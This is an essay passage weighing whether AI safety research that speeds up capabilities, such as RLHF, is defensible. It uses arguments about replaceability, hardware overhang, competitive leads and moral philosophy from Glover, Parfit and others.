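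Christiano makes the second assumption in defending the work on RLHF. He argues that losing a week in 2018 did no major harm, because so little work to reduce the risk from AI was going on then. He also expects people to do most of the effective safety work on systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show the failures that researchers need to study.

There is much evidence that safety work responds to AI progress. The British government set up AISI within a year of ChatGPT's launch. ARC Evals couldn't test whether GPT-4 could act on its own until GPT-4 existed. To the extent that AI systems do safety research themselves, the amount they do depends directly on how good they are.

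Other preparation takes time whatever AI companies do. Students need years to become researchers, and legislatures and courts can't speed up to match faster progress in AI. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, has argued that alignment research needs serial effort, meaning steps that must be done in order however many people are available. If a line of research takes ten years from start to finish, a week lost at the beginning matters as much as a week lost at the end.

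Both assumptions are therefore partly true, and giving the first even a little weight makes a large difference. If a tenth of the growth in safety work follows the calendar, the loss from the 2018 paper is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 590 person-weeks, almost six times the loss under Christiano's assumption.

People also take time to respond to progress. If newcomers need two years to notice it, retrain and find a job, the missing week comes from 2020 instead of 2018. If the speed-up happens less than two years before very powerful AI, nobody has time to respond, and the missing week is the last one before very powerful AI.

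Christiano's defence is also weaker for newer papers. If a paper published in 2026 speeds up AI by a week, the week lost is at best one from 2026, when many more people work on safety than did in 2018. Which assumption is right therefore matters less for later papers.

Late weeks may be more valuable per person, too. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study it and use it to help with safety research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before that point, at a rate of 70% a year for the next 3.6 months, and at 25% a year for the year after that. If the risk is 20%, a week in the first period lowers it by 0.02 percentage points, and a week in the second lowers it by 0.46, about 23 times as much.

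If the initial risk is 20% and people can choose both dates in this scenario, the best plan is to skip the first five years and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." On this view, an early capabilities spillover could be good, because it brings the productive period closer without shortening it.

The percentages are illustrative, however, and the scenario assumes, as Christiano does, that safety progress depends on the stage AI has reached. The plan also requires somebody to be able and willing to pause for more than a year after finishing the system. If competition rules out that pause, hurrying through the early years just means less preparation.

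### Would slowing down make progress more abrupt later?

An overhang could undo much of what a delay achieves. If companies stop improving AI while chips keep getting cheaper, they can train far larger models when they start again. Capabilities might then grow in months by as much as they otherwise would have in years, leaving little time to study each new generation of models or get used to it.

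Christiano applies this argument to RLHF. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less, then increased their investment faster once they realized their mistake. He would rather very powerful AI came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because a world already spending a lot has less room for a sudden increase. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. Bostrom also lists an overhang among many ways a pause could backfire.

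AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car began two years of very rapid progress. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. But the record didn't quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. A commenter on LessWrong considered the US navy between the world wars as another partial example, but doubted that the causes were similar.

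AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talent leave a field that has been stopped, and the talent is slow to return. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, and AI developers are among the biggest buyers of the chips they use. One reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different, because compute could be the main bottleneck and would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another participant thought a ban on only the largest training runs would hardly affect chip sales, since existing models are already profitable.

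A sudden catch-up doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful, either. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that, for the pause to do harm, the catch-up would have to be so fast that researchers had less time to work on advanced models than if nobody had paused. If the final approach to very powerful AI would have taken two years without a pause, companies would have to use up the overhang in months. The author thinks this is unlikely, because a pause would slow hardware, research and hiring together, and much of the missing work has to happen in sequence.

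The argument has also served as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that Sam Altman cited it in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. He then rushed to build far more hardware, which is the opposite of what someone worried about a hardware surplus would do. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

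Most of this debate is about bans. Unlike a ban, withholding a paper doesn't scare off investors or reduce demand for chips, so AI Impacts' explanations mostly don't apply. Optical cables are a better comparison, though AI Impacts set that case aside because no outside event had caused the pause. Progress stalled when the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, then returned to its earlier trend once engineers had made all three. A missing idea can therefore produce a pause followed by rapid catch-up.

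For most papers the jump would be too small to matter, since a 10% gain in efficiency equals only a few weeks of ordinary progress. The rare idea that triples efficiency is a better reason for concern.

The overhang argument for publication also implies that the decision to publish matters less. If rapid catch-up would have cancelled most of the delay from withholding a paper, publishing it had little effect on when more capable AI arrived. The argument then rests on the claim that gradual progress is safer than abrupt progress, which depends on how much people learn from the intermediate models.

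### A lead as time for caution

A paper can also do harm by helping followers catch up, even if it barely changes when the first very powerful AI arrives. A company with a lead can stop to test and improve its system without being overtaken. Bostrom calls this "burning" a lead and considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause. It needs no regulator or treaty, and it can't become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up.

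In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, publication shortened the lead from 212 days to 154. Suppose the leader's new system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risk falls during a pause at the rates in Bostrom's scenario. What the 58 days are worth then depends on how the leader behaves:

| How the leader uses its lead | Risk at launch with a 212-day lead | Risk at launch with a 154-day lead |
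|---|---|---|
| Pauses for all of it | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Pauses for a tenth of it | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Pauses for 30 days in any case | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Doesn't pause | 20% | 20% |

If the leader pauses for its whole lead, the paper adds 0.6 percentage points of risk by shortening that lead. The paper also brings the first arrival forward by three days, which adds less than 0.01 points if those days come out of the slow early period. If the leader uses only a tenth of its lead, the shorter lead still adds 0.4 points, because the six days the leader gives up are among the most productive. If the leader would pause for a fixed time, or not at all, shortening the lead adds no risk.

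The evidence on what leading AI companies do is anecdotal and mixed. OpenAI spent some of the months before GPT-4's release on safety tests, but it also launched ChatGPT in that time, which intensified the competition. Anthropic and Google had both held back chatbots of their own, though Google may have done so more from fear of embarrassment than of catastrophe. Google released Bard within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft released Sydney even sooner, and the results suggest that more testing would have been worthwhile.

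These cases suggest that companies sometimes wait when they feel unthreatened and hurry once a rival has moved, which would make a lead valuable. But none of the systems was thought capable of causing a global catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with a system that was.

The incentives are a concern. Binder notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Häggström fears that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, will press ahead out of ambition, even though he has written at length about how AI could go wrong. A leading developer can also use its lead to advance capabilities, by using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

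Bostrom describes current leads as a few months. In the scenario above, that is enough for the first 3.6 months of a pause, when the risk falls fastest, but not for the year of slower progress that follows. To pause for longer, the leader would have to persuade its competitors to stop too, and a paper that brings more companies close to the frontier gives it more competitors to persuade.

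## Does the argument prove too much?

If somebody else would soon have found the capability in a safety paper, somebody else would presumably soon have found the safety result too. The paper then did hardly any harm or good. A researcher who uses this argument to excuse a project's side effects seems to give up the reason for doing the project.

A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) raised this objection. The commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful on balance if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities.

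Christiano rejected both conclusions. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he replied, and he thought this was the main effect of any work in most of science and engineering. By the reader's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have been neutral, since somebody would have done it for other reasons. If nobody else would have developed RLHF, we would still have to compare its harm with its benefits.

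That seems right, but it makes publication less comfortable to defend, because researchers who take credit for bringing safety results forward also have to accept responsibility for bringing capabilities forward. Habryka complained that people working on RLHF had earlier said it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop it eventually, and that doing it earlier was valuable because safety researchers could then start on the next problem.

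Suppose a paper would do ten units of good and four of harm if nobody else ever found its results. If others would find them, and nine tenths of both the good and the harm would happen anyway, the paper adds one unit of good and 0.4 of harm, so it is still worth publishing. Replaceability can change whether a paper is worth publishing only if it reduces the good and the harm by different proportions.

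### Who else is looking, and what comes next

We might expect safety results to take longer to rediscover than capability results, because fewer people look for them. If five rival teams are looking for a capability and one for a safety result, and each team finds what it is looking for at a rate of 0.4 a year, the expected rediscovery times are six months and two and a half years. A paper containing both results therefore does harm for six months and good for two and a half years. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field was smaller, argued that very little research addressed the core difficulties and had a plan for solving them within five years.

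This works only if the two results are separate. RLHF is a single method, so a company that rediscovered it to sell a better chatbot would get the safety benefit too. One participant in the debate about RLHF tentatively suggested that safety researchers could have left the method to companies, which needed it for their products, and worked on the problems it wouldn't solve.

A commercial version might have been worse for safety, though. Christiano thought it was good to push companies towards a clean, flexible method instead of cruder fixes that didn't let them change what they were rewarding. That is part of what he meant by doing things "in a different way". But a cleaner method is probably also better for business, so this benefit may come with extra spillover.

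The two head starts can be worth different amounts even when they end on the same day. Suppose 2% of later AI progress and 20% of later safety progress depend on a method. A six-month head start then brings very powerful AI forward by 3.6 days and safety research forward by about 36 days.

Christiano's case for early work on RLHF depends on a difference of this kind. He argued that researchers can't easily work on harder problems until somebody has implemented the basic solution. More ambitious proposals also use the same ingredients as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

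Much of the follow-up work to RLHF had to wait for larger models. Christiano had expected it to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. He said the most convincing argument against the impact of his work was that most of the follow-up didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and done something more useful in the meantime. RLHF therefore gave safety research less of a head start than the dates suggest.

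*A note about differential technological development* rejects the practice of defending research on the ground that it helps safety more than capabilities. In its simplified model, very powerful AI is 26 years away. A project completes 900 years of safety work that many people could have done in parallel, but it also brings the AI two years closer. The project is still fatal, because other safety work has to happen in sequence and takes more than 24 years. The 36 days in the example are therefore worth more than the 3.6 days only if they bring forward safety work that has to happen in sequence.

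### A small share of one field, a large share of another

In Christiano's *AMA* (2021), a public question session, someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and explain why. He ranked several explanations by plausibility. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job, and the last was that he had sped up dangerous AI. The first explanation is a case of replaceability in which the replacement would have been better than the original.

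Christiano was fairly relaxed about speeding up AI because, even if he tried full-time to advance it, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner.

Suppose a group does 2% of AI research and 50% of safety research. If its members speed up AI as much as other researchers do, they bring it forward by about 7 days a year. They also produce half of that year's safety progress. Losing 7 days means losing about 2% of a year's safety progress, so the gain is about 25 times the loss.

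This is a better defence than replaceability because it doesn't require anyone else to have been close to the same discovery. If other people would have done half of everything the group did, the gain and the loss both halve, and the ratio is still 25.

The ratio assumes that every week of safety work is equally valuable, but in Bostrom's scenario from the previous section, some weeks are worth far more than others. With a 20% risk, half of the safety progress made in an early year lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while a single week at the start of the productive period lowers it by 0.46 points. If the group's work helps a follower catch up and so shortens the leader's pause by a week, the loss could be nearly as large as the gain.

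Beth Barnes, who now heads METR, objected in the same session that safety researchers may each advance AI more than the average researcher does. If they are broadly right about AI safety, they are also right about some important things in AI development that most of the field gets wrong, which could make them unusually good at advancing it. The reader who challenged Christiano in 2023 raised a related doubt, that most machine-learning researchers aren't trying to build very powerful AI. The reader also argued that capabilities are easier to advance than safety. Christiano replied that this doesn't matter, because it raises everyone's contribution to capabilities and so leaves safety researchers' share unchanged.

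The table shows how much the other two doubts could matter, using made-up figures for both:

| Assumption | Group's share of AI progress | Speed-up per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally | 2% | 7 days |
| Only a fifth of other researchers bring very powerful AI closer | 9% | 34 days |
| The group's members contribute ten times as much as others | 17% | 62 days |
| Both | 51% | 184 days |

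If only one of these doubts is correct, the group still accounts for a much larger share of safety progress than of AI progress, but if both are correct, the two shares are the same.

A factor of ten isn't absurd for influential people. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. If 10,000 people were advancing AI at the time, the average person accounted for 0.01% of the total. Christiano's estimate of his share, a few tenths of a percent, is roughly 30 times that. The typical safety researcher surely did much less to accelerate AI.

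A later critic argued that such calculations leave out the companies that safety-minded people helped to found. At about 7 days a year, the group brings AI forward by 73 days in a decade, or 2%. The earlier estimates for founding those companies ranged from 3.6 months to a year, and adding them raises the total to between 5% and 12% of the decade. That is still well below half, but it doesn't count the harm from a more competitive race. It also reflects what a whole community has done in the past. A new researcher who joins a safety team today and doesn't found a company is closer to the first row of the table.

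### Leaving safety research to AI

Some people dismiss research on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because AI systems could do it later if humanity makes them safe. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that the same argument applies to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When the post appeared, the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team was to delegate alignment research to AI, and this was also part of Anthropic's plan. Anyone who expects such a plan to succeed should place less value on the alignment research that people do now. One commenter agreed and already valued it less.

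Delegating research to AI systems weakens the argument that few others are looking for the same safety results. If an idea would take human researchers 30 years to rediscover, but AI systems will be looking for such ideas in four years, the head start is at most about four years. Delegation shortens the head start less for capabilities results, because rival companies would have found many of them within months anyway.

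The post gives several reasons for people to do some alignment research themselves. They need practice to recognise good research and to produce examples for training the AI systems that will do it. They may also learn how hard the problem is, and so whether to oppose building certain systems. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes could spread through all of them. In each case people need the results before they delegate, so a result that AI would have produced a year later may come too late to be a substitute.

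### The weapons scientist

Philosophers discussed replaceability long before MacAskill applied it to careers. In Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would do it anyway. Glover remarked that somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so the same excuse would cover almost any evil job. The excuse is still hard to refute if only consequences matter.

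Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons to explain why asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't answer the argument. A fair description of the act has to include everything that affects its consequences. If every biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, nothing would change. Similarly, it would be bad if every safety team published anything that advanced capabilities, but it might do no harm if every team published only what a rival was about to publish. We still have to find out which of these a particular team is doing.

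Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse the job. The scientist could do useful research instead. Taking the job makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues. A principled refusal slightly discredits it, whereas a rival who missed out on the job would only complain about the lack of jobs. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover conceded that side effects aren't always enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still have a good case for taking the job.

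Glover dealt separately with the excuse that an act makes too little difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers still get no lunch, but nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, however small.

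The same applies to tiny speed-ups, so a researcher whose paper really brought very powerful AI forward by half a day can't dismiss that as nothing. The bean example doesn't refute the separate excuse that somebody else would have published the same paper.

### When two teams would each have been enough

Derek Parfit discussed an extreme case of replaceability in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). Two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, so neither shooter changes whether the victim dies. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm.

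Four years later he changed his mind about the explanation. In the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Each of the two murderers can be guilty without such an appeal, for instance because neither could be sure that the other would hit.

A safety team rarely knows whether a rival is about to publish the same method. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team will publish it this week, and a 20% chance that nobody else will for two years. The safety team's work will probably make no difference to when the method appears, but on average it still brings the method forward by almost five months.

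An appeal to groups also needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Björn Petersson observed that if taking part in a harm is different from adding to it, something else must make an act part of the set, perhaps its relation to the other acts or a causal feature they share. It isn't obvious whether a safety paper that nobody at an AI company has read belongs to the set of acts that speed up AI.

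The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides credit or blame among several parties. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. If either of two teams would have been enough, the team that joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. A simple counterfactual gives both teams nothing, because each would have succeeded without the other.

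The last row of this table applies both methods to a discovery that team A makes in January. Team B would have made it eight months later, and without either team nobody would have made it for two years.

| Situation | Counterfactual credit for A and B | Shapley value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either team is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both teams are necessary | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A is eight months ahead of B | 8 months and 0 | 16 months and 8 months |

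In the last row, A adds 24 months if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, an average of 16. B adds 16 months if it joins first and none if it joins second, an average of 8. These Shapley values add up to the full 24 months, which makes them attractive for dividing a prize. But if A had withheld the discovery, it would have been delayed by eight months, so anyone who used A's Shapley value to estimate the speed-up would get twice the right answer.

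Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objected to equal shares because a person's share of a group's result doesn't show whether that person's own act changed anything. Parfit's rescue example, retold in Philosophy Now, shows how shares can lead to a bad decision. Four people can together save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of them, but a fifth person will take your place if you go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, 110 people survive instead of 100. Counting shares still favors joining the group, because your share of the miners would be at least 20, which is more than ten.

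Safety researchers often have to choose between a crowded topic and a neglected one. Splitting credit equally among contributors makes the crowded topic look attractive even when other people would finish the work anyway. Judging projects by their counterfactual impact favours the neglected topic, where spillover also tends to be smallest.

The counterfactual method also gives an odd result, shown in the second row of the table. If two people together save two lives and both are necessary, each can claim to have saved two. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends this answer and says that Parfit settled the matter decades ago. Sempere, in *Shapley values II* (2020), is less confident that any method can be fully satisfactory, and outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems. To decide whether to publish,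 though, we only need to know what publication changes, so people's claims don't need to add up to the total.

### When everyone relies on the argument

People who have to act together can choose badly if each considers only the counterfactual effect of their own action. In an example from *Counterfactual credit assignment*, Alice and Bob each press a red or a green button. Each green press saves two chickens. If both press red, they save three in total, but a single red press saves none. If Alice expects Bob to press red, she presses red too, because that saves three chickens and pressing green would save only two. Bob reasons the same way. They save three chickens when they could have saved four, even though each predicted the other's choice correctly.

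Something similar can happen with research. Suppose six teams are looking for a dangerous capability, each with a discovery rate of 0.4 a year, and outsiders have a combined rate of 0.2. The expected wait is 4.6 months. If one team stops, the wait rises to 5.5 months, so every team can truthfully say that it makes less than a month's difference. If all six stop, the wait is five years. Together they bring the capability forward by about 55 months, eleven times the sum of their separate effects.

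No team in this example has reason to stop alone to gain a long delay, but all of them have reason to agree to stop. The replaceability argument assumes that the other teams' behaviour is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* contrasts such "single player" reasoning with reasoning about a community whose members can respond to one another. A donor who reasons as a single player might try to give only when nobody else will. If every donor does this, good charities wait for money while donors wait for one another, so the article recommends contributing a fair share. A field in which everyone relies on replaceability could therefore neglect useful safety work as well as publish dangerous results.

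Acting on the argument can also make it true. If teams publish because they expect their rivals to, each publication confirms the expectation. Glover called such self-reinforcing effects "spirals". In a run on a currency, for instance, each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. A team that holds back may start a spiral in the other direction, though Glover admitted it is hard to know where a spiral begins.

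Christiano also noted that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because whoever is least worried is most likely to do it. If five of six teams would hold a result back and the sixth would publish it, only the five can say that publication is inevitable, because the sixth team's own decision makes it so.

Glover thought a way of reasoning could be right even if it would be disastrous for everybody to adopt it, and that a person might have to practise it in secret. Safety researchers can hardly keep the replaceability argument secret, since they use it to justify themselves to colleagues and critics.

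### Acts the argument may not excuse

Many people think some acts are wrong even if someone else would have done them anyway. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that replaceability "has no moral limit to what it can justify", from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill had ruled out such work partly because decent people couldn't bring themselves to do it and because it would damage effective altruism's reputation. The article replies that people who think of themselves as good have often done terrible things, and that drug lords who build schools can be very popular.

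In a comment on the article, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that the replaceability argument stops applying when an act seriously violates someone's rights. A hired killer violates the victim's rights whether or not another killer is available. A banker who indirectly contributes to harm through a lawful market usually violates nobody's rights, so the banker can reasonably consider what would have happened otherwise. The article's author doubted that the line is so clear. If ten killers each gave the same victim a dose of poison that was harmless alone but fatal with the other nine, all ten would still be doing something reprehensible.

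Glover discussed a broader principle from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He admired people who live by it but didn't accept it as a guide to action. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers about to shoot twenty captives offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. A visitor who refuses has killed no one, but nineteen more people die. Glover thought refusing could amount to caring too much about one's own virtue.

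Publishing a training method is closer to the banker's case than to the killer's. The harm is indirect, it depends on what many other people do, and the researcher may reasonably expect more good than harm. These points apply less clearly to someone who builds a system they believe has a substantial chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk. If that violates those people's rights, Chappell's limit applies, and it doesn't matter how soon another company would have built the same system.
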